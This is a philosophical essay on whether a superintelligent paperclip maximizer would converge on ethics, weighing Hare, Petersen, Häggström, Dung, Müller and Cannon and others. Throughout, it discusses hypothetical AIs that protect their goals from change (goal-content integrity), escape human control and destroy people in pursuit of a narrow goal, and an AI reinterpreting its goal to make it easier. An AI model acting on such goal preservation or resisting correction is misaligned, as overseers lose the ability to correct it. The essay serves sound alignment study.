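Even if all these criticisms fail and Hare's new argument defeats every human fanatic, the paperclip maximizer can still avoid it at the first step by not making moral judgments. It doesn't need to say that it ought to dismantle the town, any more than B needed to say that he ought to imprison A. Hare accepted that anyone can escape morality in this way. He was explaining what people commit themselves to when they ask moral questions, and he didn't claim that every intelligent agent has to ask them.

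If the maximizer did use moral language, it could meet the demand to universalize, as the Nazi did. The second step requires it to know what the residents' position is like. It will probably learn a good deal about them, if only to predict whether they will barricade the roads. But it can record "this resident wants very much to live" as a fact about the resident and use it to plan a route, without itself ever coming to want the resident to live. Hare could insist that such a machine doesn't *fully* know what the resident's position is like. That may be right, just as Pearce may be right that an insentient machine lacks full-spectrum intelligence, but the machine could still dismantle the town.

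The problem with the third step is Hare's argument for it. He held that "'I' is not wholly a descriptive word but in part prescriptive." He thought that when I call someone "I", I express "a considerably greater concern for the satisfaction of his preferences" than for other people's. So when I imagine that the person in pain is me, I already care about stopping the pain.

This builds the concern premise into the meaning of a pronoun. It may be a fair description of how people use "I", but a machine also needs to keep track of which arm it is moving and which battery is running low, and it can do this without any special concern for the thing it is tracking. If we insist that "I" always expresses concern, the maximizer doesn't have that word. It has another word for the same machine, and conditional reflection doesn't apply to that word. Imagining itself in the resident's place would then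 be like imagining a wrench there, because doing so wouldn't engage any desire the maximizer already has.

### Zen teachers and the Pacific War

Hare's Nazi is an invented character who keeps his sense of self and sacrifices himself. In wartime Japan, religious teachers used the doctrine of no-self to support killing. Brian Victoria, a historian and Sōtō Zen priest, documented this in *Zen at War* (1997).

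He describes Sugimoto Gorō, an army officer who trained under the Zen master Yamazaki Ekijū and died fighting in China in 1937. Sugimoto wrote that Zen was important for soldiers because it helped them get rid of the self and become one with the emperor's will. His book became popular with young officers, and Yamazaki praised him as a model. Harada Daiun Sōgaku, a respected Zen master, wrote in 1939 that a soldier ordered to march should just march, and one ordered to shoot should just shoot. He called this an expression of the highest wisdom.

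Sugimoto wanted to remove self-concern, and he already had loyalty to the emperor to take its place. That loyalty came from Japanese schools and the army rather than from the doctrine of no-self. Giving up the self removed the wish to survive, one of the main motives that could compete with that loyalty.

Some Zen writers also applied the doctrine to the enemy. The seventeenth-century monk Takuan told a master swordsman that the sword, the man who wields it and the man about to be struck are all empty. In the earlier formula, this sets every b to 0, so what the swordsman does depends on his other goals or his orders.

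D. T. Suzuki, who introduced many Western readers to Zen, quoted Takuan with approval. In *Zen and Japanese Culture*, he described a swordsman who wishes nobody harm and whose sword seems to do the killing by itself. He also wrote that Zen has no political doctrine and can be combined with fascism, anarchism, communism or democracy. Victoria regards passages like these as support for Japanese militarism.

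Kemmyō Taira Satō, a Buddhist priest and former student of Suzuki's, defended him in *D. T. Suzuki and the Question of War* (2008), arguing that Victoria took the passages out of context. According to Satō, Suzuki was writing about the history and psychology of the samurai, and often used the sword as an image for cutting through one's own ego. Satō also cites private letters in which Suzuki criticized the militarists. Victoria replied that Suzuki's opposition to war with the United States doesn't mean he opposed the earlier war in China.

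The point about no-self doesn't depend on who is right about what Suzuki believed. After the war, Suzuki wrote that *satori*, the Zen experience of awakening, isn't enough to judge whether a war is right or wrong, and that Zen priests also need ordinary knowledge and reasoning. He was criticising the Zen establishment for having lacked them. If he was right, someone can see through the self and still need other ways to work out what to do.

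Victoria's evidence is mostly what teachers and officers wrote, which doesn't show how many soldiers fought differently because of Zen teaching, and men with no interest in Zen fought just as hard. Some of the teachers may have repeated a doctrine without having had the insight it describes. That is harder to believe of Harada, whose authority rested on his reputation for awakening. Anyone who says that no truly awakened person could have supported the war risks making the claim true by definition.

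Many of these writers also thought they were being compassionate. They described the war as a way to bring peace to Asia, or killing as a mercy to people who would otherwise do evil. To that extent, they were mistaken about the facts of what the war was doing to people, and better information might have corrected them. The same is true of Hare's impure Nazi, whose ideal rests on false beliefs about Jews, but not of a paperclip maximizer, whose goal doesn't rest on a false belief.

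The Zen teachers also had other commitments that critics could appeal to. They had all accepted the first Buddhist precept, which forbids killing. In 1992, the Sōtō school published a statement of repentance that condemned its support for the war as a violation of Buddhist teaching. A paperclip maximizer has only one final goal, so it has no other commitment by which it could come to judge that goal a mistake.

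## An argument that starts from goals and not from self-interest

A paperclip maximizer has only one final goal, but it may not know exactly what that goal requires. It might have to work out whether staples count, for example. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues that an agent in this position would have to reason about its own final goal, and that this reasoning could lead it to ethics. Petersen was playing devil's advocate against Bostrom and tried to rely mostly on principles that Bostrom already accepts. The argument goes roughly like this:

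1. Programmers can't fully specify a goal of any real complexity.
2. So an agent with such a goal has to learn what its final goal is, and it wants to get this right. *(Motive)*
3. It learns by looking for the most coherent fit among its beliefs and aims.
4. A coherent agent's aims fit with those of its future selves.
5. Because people can copy and edit software, no sharp line separates a program's future selves from its descendants, or its past selves from its ancestors.
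6. So the agent's aims must also fit with those of its designers and, through them, with everyone else's.
7. Fitting one's aims to everyone's is ethical reasoning, or something very close to it.

Petersen's argument starts from an agent's wish to get its goal right, and that goal can be about paperclips. The argument therefore doesn't require the maximizer to care about its own welfare. Petersen tries to blur the boundary between different agents' goals, not their interests.

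### Learning what counts as a paperclip

Programming languages have no built-in term for "paperclip", so someone has to define it. Petersen asks whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long, or so flimsy that it would snap at once, or exists only in a computer simulation. He also asks whether paperclips count if nobody could ever use them, because the machine is turning all the people and paper into more paperclips. Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but not all. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more things like it wouldn't help much, because something can resemble the sample in its shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

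The machine would have to learn the rest. Learning an instrumental goal is easy enough, since the maximizer can keep mining ore if this leads to more paperclips and stop if it doesn't. Learning a final goal is harder, because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the maximizer revises its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything.

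Petersen's solution is *specificationism*, the view that some practical reasoning consists in making a vague goal more precise. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money in *A Christmas Carol*, we can say either that he acquired a better final goal or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what that involved. Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between these descriptions.

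*Coherence* guides the process. The agent adjusts its beliefs and aims together until they support one another as well as possible, and it may revise any of them. If the maximizer finds that its goal both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres, it has to give up one demand. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide an agent's reasoning but too formal to be a further goal. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he compares the task to planning the tables at a wedding, where you score how well each pair of guests gets on and look for the seating plan with the highest total.

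### Consistency over time

To show that coherence limits what an agent can want, Petersen returns to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Petersen disagrees with Bostrom's claim that this man could still be an excellent planner, and borrows a character named Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday arrives it will no longer be in the future, so she will be horrified and cancel. She therefore has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail.

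Bostrom's principle of *goal-content integrity* says that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals, which is why Gandhi refuses the pill. Petersen argues that Hortense violates this principle, since her goals change twice a week. Street thought it more natural to describe her as two agents at war in one body than as a single agent with an odd preference.

But someone can be indifferent to future Tuesdays without inner conflict. Street also imagined a man whose mind changes every Tuesday so that he feels pain without minding it. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell objects that this man may just be avoiding suffering, since pain on Tuesdays doesn't make him suffer. Chappell instead imagines a man whose preference never changes, even on Tuesdays, and whose pain feels just as bad then as on other days. He chooses intense suffering on Tuesday,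 when he will falsely believe it is Wednesday, over moderate suffering on Wednesday.

Chappell thinks this is still just as irrational. But the man's aims don't conflict over time, so if he is irrational, it must be because of what he wants. The paperclip maximizer is more like him than like Hortense, because it always wants the same thing. Requiring consistency over time counts against goals that keep changing, but a strange goal can stay the same.

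### From copies to designers to everyone

Bostrom points out that advanced software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and redesign their own personalities, so a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggests that, for some purposes, we could divide it into *teleological threads*, each united by its final values. If a copy or redesigned descendant keeps the maximizer's goal, the maximizer may not care whether that program is *itself*.

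Petersen uses this idea against a standard objection to extending prudence to other people. The objection is that I later get the benefit of a sacrifice I make for my future self, but not of one I make for you. It works only if there is a clear fact about which future person is me. Parfit denied that there is any such deep fact, and Petersen thinks that duplicating a program would make Parfit's point vivid.

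Petersen then follows the thread back in time. The maximizer directs its successors towards its goals, just as its predecessors directed it towards theirs. He counts its human designers among those predecessors, since their being made of carbon makes no difference to the thread. The maximizer can guess why people want paperclips and why they might not want more of them. It therefore concludes that its goal was to maximize *useful* paperclips, which gives it a reason to leave some people and paper in the world.

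Maximizing useful paperclips isn't yet an ethical goal, because the machine might keep people alive only to make them file documents all day. Petersen also raises the problem that the designer might be a mad scientist who wants revenge on her first boss, the owner of an office supply store, and plans to turn everyone into paperclips. He answers that the scientist also has predecessors, and that the maximizer will find no sharp line between her goals and those of other humans.

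The agent will find that people's goals conflict. Petersen expects it to reconcile them in the same way it has already reconciled conflicting considerations in working out its own goal. He thinks that forming one's own goals by seeking coherence among all creatures' goals plausibly just is ethical reasoning. He compares it to Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

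### Does the thread run backwards?

Petersen describes the extension to predecessors as his own addition to Bostrom's principles, and it is probably the weakest part of the argument. An agent has a reason to want its successors to share its goal, because their actions will affect whether it achieves that goal. But this doesn't give it a reason to adopt its predecessors' goals.

Suppose the maximizer counts every paperclip, but its designers wanted only useful ones. If it passes its present goal on to its successors, they will make ten million paperclips. If it adopts the designers' goal and passes that on, they will spare the town and make nine million. The first option is better by its present standard, so the reasoning that leads it to protect its goal in the future also counts against adopting the designers' goal now.

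Including the designers in the thread is also a problem. Bostrom divides threads by their final values, so the designers belong to the maximizer's thread only if they share its final values, which is what Petersen was trying to establish. If Petersen says instead that they belong because they created the machine and gave it a purpose, then two agents can belong to the same thread and want different things. Someone can know that their grandparents hoped the family would always keep the farm, and still become a dentist without being incoherent.

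Petersen's later paper illustrates this with human evolution. Natural selection gave humans desires to eat, have sex and care for their young, which lead enough people to reproduce. But people have found ways to enjoy sex without reproducing, and Petersen doesn't think that reproduction is our one true final goal. Evolution has no intentions, so the comparison with a designer is imperfect. Still, the example shows that we can understand why we have a desire without adopting the purpose it served.

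The step from the designers to everyone else relies on there being no sharp line between their goals. But many real differences lack sharp lines. If you slowly straighten a paperclip, there may be no exact moment when it stops being one, yet the maximizer can still prefer a paperclip to a straight piece of wire. Likewise, its goals can be clearly different from ours even if we can imagine a series of agents in between.

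Petersen's better reply is that a machine still working out its goal has no settled goal of its own to protect, so there may not yet be a fact about whether it shares a thread with its designers. If he is right, the machine can't reject their goal simply because it would lead to fewer paperclips, since it hasn't decided what counts as a paperclip. Whether the designers' wishes should influence that decision depends on how the machine learns.

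### Knowing what the designers wanted

A machine can know what its designers wanted without wanting it too. Dung makes a similar point about moral knowledge in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. A superintelligence might give the best answers to ethical questions and write excellent ethics papers, but have no motive to act on them. It might also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it.

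Dung considers the objection that people often reflect on their final goals and change them. He replies that our most basic goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. He also suggests that an AI's final goals might come from a process separate from its reasoning, even if ours don't.

Petersen could respond that this assumes the goal is already definite. AI-VL, a design Bostrom discusses, shows what it might mean for an AI to be unsure of its goal. The AI considers many *utility functions*, which are rules for scoring outcomes, and assigns each a probability of being the correct one. It then acts on the average of their scores, weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the evidence and on a fixed *value criterion*, which specifies what makes a utility function correct.

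Suppose the maximizer is considering two utility functions. One counts all paperclips and the other counts only useful ones. Plan A dismantles a town and yields ten million paperclips. Plan B spares the town and yields nine million. The townspeople are the only people who would ever use any of them, so Plan A's paperclips are useless. If *p* is the probability that only useful paperclips count, the expected scores in millions are:

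Plan A: (1 − p) × 10 + p × 0 = 10(1 − p)

Plan B: (1 − p) × 9 + p × 9 = 9

The maximizer spares the town if *p* is above 0.1, so even a modest chance that usefulness matters is enough. But if Plan A would yield a hundred million paperclips, *p* has to be above 0.91.

The source of *p* is crucial. If the value criterion is "whatever my designers meant by 'paperclip'", the fact that people use paperclips to hold paper together is strong evidence that usefulness matters. If the criterion is instead "whatever best matches the objects in these photographs", an unused paperclip looks just like a used one, and the designers' reasons for wanting paperclips are irrelevant. Two machines with these different criteria could both reason coherently and know the same facts about people, but each machine's criterion would determine whether those people's wishes matter.

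Petersen discusses an example of Bostrom's in which an AI's final goal is to realise whatever values Bostrom has described in an envelope. The AI would have a reason to learn about Bostrom to guess what he wrote. It would also have little reason to harm people in the meantime, since that would probably violate those values.

The part of Petersen's case that holds up is his argument from goals. If an agent is unsure of its final goal, and its criterion for getting that goal right refers to what people want, it has a reason to study people and be careful with them. It doesn't need to care about its own welfare or believe anything about personal identity. But someone has to give it that criterion. Bostrom also points out that learning changes the AI's beliefs about its goal, not the goal itself.

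Without a fixed criterion, an agent that could adjust its goal to fit the facts might make the goal easier to achieve. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, as when someone decides they didn't want the grapes they can't reach. A paperclip maximizer that did this could decide that paperclips needn't be useful, since it could then make more of them.

### A coherent Caligula

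Some followers of Kant, including Korsgaard, think that merely being a consistent agent commits you to morality. Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, replied to Korsgaard with the example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximize suffering. Petersen accepts that such a person seems possible, so he doesn't rely on coherence alone. His argument also relies on beliefs about copying and identity that he expects any superintelligence to have.

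Those beliefs seem unlikely to reform Caligula. Suffering is a vague enough goal that he might have to learn whether boredom counts. He could accept that no deep fact separates him from his successors, and make sure that they are cruel too. He could even study everyone's goals and form a coherent plan that accounts for them all, in order to frustrate as many as possible. Petersen's argument works only if the agent treats other people's goals as things to promote, which coherence doesn't require.

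Caligula is also a problem for constructivists, who think that what we have reason to do depends on our own judgments about what matters. As *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* notes, their view seems to imply that a coherent Caligula who thinks he has a reason to torture people really does have one.

The same article describes how Street, a constructivist, resolves some conflicts between a person's judgments. Suppose a woman thinks she should eat a bowl of chili and also that she should live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, which she is allergic to. The judgment about her health wins because it is more deeply held and many of her other judgments support it. For a maximizer that learns its designers would hate to see their town dismantled, this method favors dismantling the town anyway. Almost everything the maximizer cares about, from ore to electricity,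 matters to it because of paperclips, so the paperclip goal has by far the most support.

### Does an agent have to keep its goal?

Some of these replies to Petersen assume that the maximizer would protect its present goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to your ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing your ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

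A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* explains the argument with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half painted, but she no longer wants it to be blue, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has.

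The critic objects that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and keeping that goal was a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues reply that letting a goal lapse is a special case, because the goal is no longer hers by the time the failure happens. The critic answers that irrationality about means depends on whether you neglect a means you know is necessary, not on when the failure happens. This seems right if Marian cares about whether the wall ends up blue, and not just about achieving whatever goals she has at the time.

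Other commenters similarly distinguish two ways an agent could evaluate the future. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for two days. After the first day, it can edit itself to want mountains instead of paperclips. The world already has a million mountains. If the machine makes the edit, it will make no more paperclips.

| How the machine scores the two days | Keeps its goal | Edits its goal |
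|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| By the goal it has on each day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,010 |

A machine that judges all future outcomes by its present goal refuses the edit, while a machine that judges each day by the goal it has that day would readily accept it. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer is the first kind, because his formula adds up paperclips over the lifetime of the universe, regardless of what goal the machine has later. The maximizer therefore has a reason to protect its goal even if the timing argument is correct about some other agents.

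Southan denies that the argument depends on either way of scoring. He says that a goal is just an end that an agent intends to bring about, and that the argument concerns what rationality requires of any agent with a goal. He also agrees that keeping a goal is usually rational. He claims only that it wouldn't be instrumentally irrational for AIs to abandon their goals, and he doesn't predict that they will.

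If he is right, a maximizer that adopted its designers' goals wouldn't be making a mistake. But this doesn't give the maximizer a reason to adopt them, and it could just as rationally switch from paperclips to staples. The timing argument also weakens Petersen's case against Hortense, which relied partly on Bostrom's claim that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their goals.

Bostrom allows exceptions to that claim. An agent might change its final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because others have preferences about what its goals should be. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. But a maximizer would make these changes because it expected them to produce more paperclips, so the exceptions don't lead it towards ethics in general.

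### Simple goals and the 30% estimate

Petersen concedes that his argument doesn't apply to a superintelligence whose goal is too simple to need learning. For example, programmers might specify the exact alloy, shape and range of sizes that count as a paperclip, and leave the machine to work out how to make as many as possible. He writes that "we would still be in serious trouble" if that is enough to produce a superintelligence.

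He is inclined to doubt that it is enough. The content of a goal might depend partly on the means an agent has for pursuing it, so an agent with a huge range of means would have a complex goal. Or a simple reward signal might not be enough to support genuine thought. But he offers these only as possibilities. Dung points out that developers can train sophisticated systems to maximize something as simple as the score in a video game, though whether this would work for the full range of abilities a superintelligence needs is an open question.

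Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because he finds each claim in the argument plausible but thinks they are much less likely to all be true. For example, if five independent claims are each 80% likely, the chance that all are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. His estimate seems too high, because even if he is right about learning, coherence and copying, the maximizer has no evident reason to adopt its predecessors' goals.

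By 2020, Petersen was calling the comfort offered by his earlier paper "pretty cold". In *Machines learning values*, he asks how people could design a superintelligence to learn good values. He still thinks it should seek coherence, but he says no agent could seek coherence only for its own sake. An agent needs some initial aims, which could be for food or for images of paperclips.

It also needs a way to weigh those aims. Petersen uses the example of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. He imagines Raiffa scoring each job for research, comfort and culture:

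| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain total | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard wins with one set of weights and Columbia with the other, and either choice is consistent. A machine trying to reconcile everyone's goals would face the same problem on a much larger scale. It could take every person's wishes into account and still dismantle the town if it gave enough weight to paperclips.

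Petersen proposes giving the machine many simple values that together point to a complex one. To teach it to care about human happiness, designers might reward it for signs such as smiles, laughter, people's own reports of happiness and a lack of coercion. Any one of these would be easy to fake, but in trying to balance them all, the machine might work out that one thing usually lies behind them and come to aim at that. Petersen admits that the right mixture would be very hard to find. He thinks we couldn't rely on trial and error, because after a first error with a superintelligence we probably wouldn't get another try.

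## Adding a premise about objective value

Coherence couldn't give Petersen's machine its first aims, so they had to come from somewhere else. But if some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants, an intelligent enough machine might discover which ones are. Many people who doubt the orthogonality thesis reason this way. They add a value premise, usually that suffering is bad, and expect a superintelligence to act on it even if it started out wanting only paperclips. Armstrong wrote his defence of the thesis partly to make such people argue for that expectation instead of treating it as the default.

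Astra's argument on Qualia Computing takes *valence realism* as its value premise. This is the view that an experience's valence, how good or bad it feels, is an objective feature of the world. There may be a fact about how bad a toothache feels, which a good enough brain scanner could measure. It's a further claim that this badness gives anyone a reason to stop the toothache. A defender of convergence needs that claim too, because a paperclip maximizer could accept the scanner's reading without being moved to stop the toothache.

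### Three claims

Getting from objective value to a well-behaved superintelligence takes three claims:

- *Existence claim.* Some things, such as suffering, are bad whatever any agent wants.
- *Discovery claim.* A superintelligence would come to know this.
- *Motivation claim.* Knowing it would move the superintelligence strongly enough to outweigh its other goals.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls this kind of combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it's true but doesn't rule it out.

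Philosophers are more sympathetic to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards it. About 41% accepted or leaned towards *moral internalism*, which ties moral judgment to motivation. If the two views were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. The argument for convergence needs both views, and only a minority of specialists hold both, though a survey can't establish whether they are right.

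Moral realists needn't be valence realists either. *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (Kammerer, 2024) argues that consciousness probably isn't especially important to value. In Kammerer's view, conscious states are unlikely to ground value in a way that their closest unconscious counterparts don't. If he's right, a machine that discovered every moral truth could find that how pain feels isn't particularly significant.

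The Tall Order might not save us even if it's true. Häggström takes up a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far less efficient than that, so the machine would turn us into hedonium too. The convergence claim would be true in this case, since the machine would be acting ethically, but we would still be destroyed. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine leaves us the Milky Way.

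### Would a superintelligence find out?

The best argument for the discovery claim comes from Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could escape human control would need *general* intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. People can ask whether their goals are worth having and sometimes change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same.

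Müller and Cannon imagine a much better Go-playing program. In the usual stories about AI risk, it can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet it never seems to consider that stabbing the opponent would hurt, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. The program becomes dangerous only when it reasons about things beyond the board, such as banks and power stations. Müller and Cannon can't see why it would be able to reason about those things but not about ethics. An adult playing chess with a small child can see the winning move and also understand that the point of the game is for the child to have fun.

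A defender of convergence can also appeal to mathematics. We expect a superintelligence to know more mathematics than we do, even though nobody has observed a number. If pure reasoning can lead it to mathematical truths, perhaps it can lead it to moral truths as well. Being able to imagine a brilliant reasoner who is hopeless at just one subject doesn't make such a reasoner likely.

Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it's true. A more intelligent agent will find it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go program can consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, but it will reject the thought if "utility" means games won, because "other things being equal" holds the number of wins fixed.

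This is too quick, since a realist never meant "utility" in the program's own sense. Häggström sees the problem and tries two meanings that don't depend on the program's goal. Killing everyone might involve more violations of the Ten Commandments, or it might lower the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The program could easily learn that both are true, but it could then disregard them and go back to winning at Go.

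The philosopher John Danaher raises a different doubt in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 9*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book. If intelligence is the ability to get what you want, an intelligent agent may not need true beliefs about everything. Danaher compares this to Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours beliefs that help us survive, whether or not they are true. This also weakens the comparison with mathematics, because a paperclip maximizer's factories will fail if it gets its calculus wrong, but it could be wrong about whether suffering is bad and still make just as many paperclips.

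Still, a machine that had to predict and persuade people would learn a great deal about ethics. Müller and Cannon are probably right that the subject would be accessible to it. Dung grants this, so the dispute is mainly about the motivation claim.

### Would finding out change what it does?

Danaher's "motivating belief objection" to the orthogonality thesis is that some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them. If the belief that suffering is bad is one of these, no agent could hold it and be indifferent to suffering.

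Häggström repeats the familiar argument that a paperclip maximizer might resist a change of goal because it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result. He allows for odd cases, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer changes its goal, and offers a mountain of paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then change its goal, but only because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

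The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow standard. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximize paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a final goal can survive the discovery of moral truths, which is what the other side denies. He is right to concede this, since describing a paperclip maximizer in detail doesn't prove that one could understand ethics and keep its goal.

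If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could end up with almost any goals, while the Tall Order implies that all AIs would end up with the same ones. Armstrong pointed out to Häggström that there are also possibilities in between. Perhaps an AI could end up with one of a few sets of goals, depending on the goals it started with. Designers would then have to choose the starting goals carefully, even though they couldn't choose just any final goals.

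Dung addresses the motivation claim more directly by granting the strongest form of internalism, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. The familiar problem case is the *amoralist*, who might teach ethics brilliantly and give excellent advice but have no motivation to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgments. When an amoralist calls something "wrong", they might be accurately reporting how other people use the word, as an atheist does when calling something "sacred" in a lecture on religion.

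Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this. It implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

His argument shows why the discovery and motivation claims are hard to defend together. If knowing that suffering is bad includes being moved by it, the motivation claim is at least partly true by definition. But the maximizer could then know everything else about suffering, including what moral philosophers write about it, and still lack this knowledge. If the knowledge doesn't include being moved, the maximizer can have it without changing what it does. To defend both claims, one has to show that intelligence itself produces the motive.

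Bostrom had allowed for a superb planner that can't grasp moral facts, and for one whose other desires outweigh its moral beliefs. He also thought a highly intelligent system might have nothing clearly corresponding to human beliefs and desires, in which case it's hard to say what a motivating belief would be. Danaher expects a staunch realist to insist that moral beliefs would be the strongest motives. But in people they often aren't, since many believe they should give more to charity and don't. The realist can call this a failure of rationality. The realist can also call the maximizer irrational, as the critical version of Parfit's Present-aim Theory allows, but a maximizer that is irrational in this sense can still plan.

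Müller and Cannon consider the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation, and they wonder whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all could exist or be dangerous. But a paperclip maximizer lacks only moral motivation and is strongly motivated to make paperclips. Their better point is that someone who relies on the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. The objector needs only the premise that moral insight can leave an agent's goal unchanged.

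Astra's argument avoids this difficulty by assuming that every conscious mind already cares about good experience. The argument therefore works only if the machine is conscious. Astra argues on Qualia Computing that it would be, because evolution produced elaborate conscious minds, which seems wasteful if it could have produced general intelligence without consciousness.

A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Is the Orthogonality Thesis Defensible* replied that the same reasoning would rule out useful quantum computers, since evolution never produced those either. The commenter added that Astra's argument would also rule out Genghis Khan. The second objection isn't quite fair, because Astra's prediction is about minds smarter than ours, and Genghis Khan presumably never considered whether everyone is the same subject. A more basic problem is that consciousness doesn't show that a mind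 ultimately wants good experience. People who die for a cause are conscious, and insisting that they really wanted pleasant feelings repeats the mistake that Butler exposed in egoists.

Johnson's reply in the same post depends less on what minds want. If valence is objectively real, Johnson thinks it would be a natural goal for very different AIs to coordinate around as a Schelling point, which is an option that people converge on without communicating because it stands out, such as meeting at noon under the station clock. This might well help agents who are looking for something to agree on, but a paperclip maximizer would join them only if it expected more paperclips as a result.

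### What the boundary premise contributes

Astra's argument combines objective value with open individualism. How much open individualism adds depends on whether the value premise is impersonal or personal. On an *impersonal* premise, suffering is bad whoever has it, while on a *personal* one, each subject's pain is bad for that subject. Mitchell, in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, gives the example of a torturer drilling into someone's tooth. The drilling damages the tooth and frightens the victim, but the unpleasant pain is arguably also bad for the victim in itself. You could be sure that your own pain is bad for you in itself and have no opinion on whether it gives anyone else a reason to act.

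Combining these two value premises with the boundary premise gives four cases:

| Value premise | Boundary in place | Boundary dissolved |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering is bad, whoever has it | Reason to prevent all suffering | Reason to prevent all suffering |
| Each subject's pain is bad for that subject | Reason to prevent one's own pain | Reason to prevent all pain, if one is a subject of pain |

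Suppose a machine's plan would cause the people of a town 500 units of pain and the machine none. On the impersonal premise, the plan has 500 units of badness whether the machine and the townspeople are one subject or thousands. On the personal premise, the plan isn't bad for the machine while the self-other boundary is in place, but becomes 500 units bad for it once the boundary dissolves.

The boundary premise still has some use once the impersonal premise is added. Someone might agree that all suffering is bad but claim a special right to prioritize relieving their own, much as Sidgwick thought it could be rational to refuse to sacrifice one's own happiness for the general good. Dissolving the boundary would undermine that claim. But a paperclip maximizer doesn't put itself first, so it has no such claim to undermine. Its behaviour depends entirely on whether it discovers that suffering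 is bad and whether the discovery motivates it.

On the personal premise, the boundary is decisive, but only for something that can feel pain. If there is one subject of experience, that subject feels nothing in a machine that has no experiences, so the town's 500 units of pain are no more the machine's than a bulldozer's. For the boundary to matter to a machine that feels pain, the machine must also mind that pain. An agent that minds its own pain for its own sake has a self-interested goal, so it already satisfies the concern premise.

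The defender therefore faces a dilemma. The impersonal premise makes the boundary premise nearly redundant, while the personal premise gives it a substantial role but limits the argument to an AI that feels pain and cares about it. The original boundary argument addressed that same kind of agent.

One solution is to derive the impersonal premise from the personal one. I learn from my own toothache that pain is bad. If nothing deep separates me from you, the badness can't depend on the toothache being mine, so yours must be bad too. Pearce seems to mean something like this when he describes rationality, in comments collected on HedWeb, as a God's-eye view that gives impartial weight to every first-person perspective. This is probably the best way to combine the two premises. But the reasoning has to start from felt pain, so a machine that had never felt anything would have nothing to generalise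 from.

### Does understanding pain mean being moved by it?

A defender can reply that no superintelligence would stay in that position, because it would want to understand people fully. The defender can then argue, as Pearce does about full-spectrum superintelligence, that a machine that really understood our pain would have to be moved by it, whatever its original goals were.

Kahane (2010) supports part of this in *Feeling pain for the very first time*. He draws on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but learns something new when she first sees red. Kahane argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new *normative* knowledge, which is knowledge of what there is reason to do. If he is right, a maximizer that knew about pain only from textbooks would not know something important.

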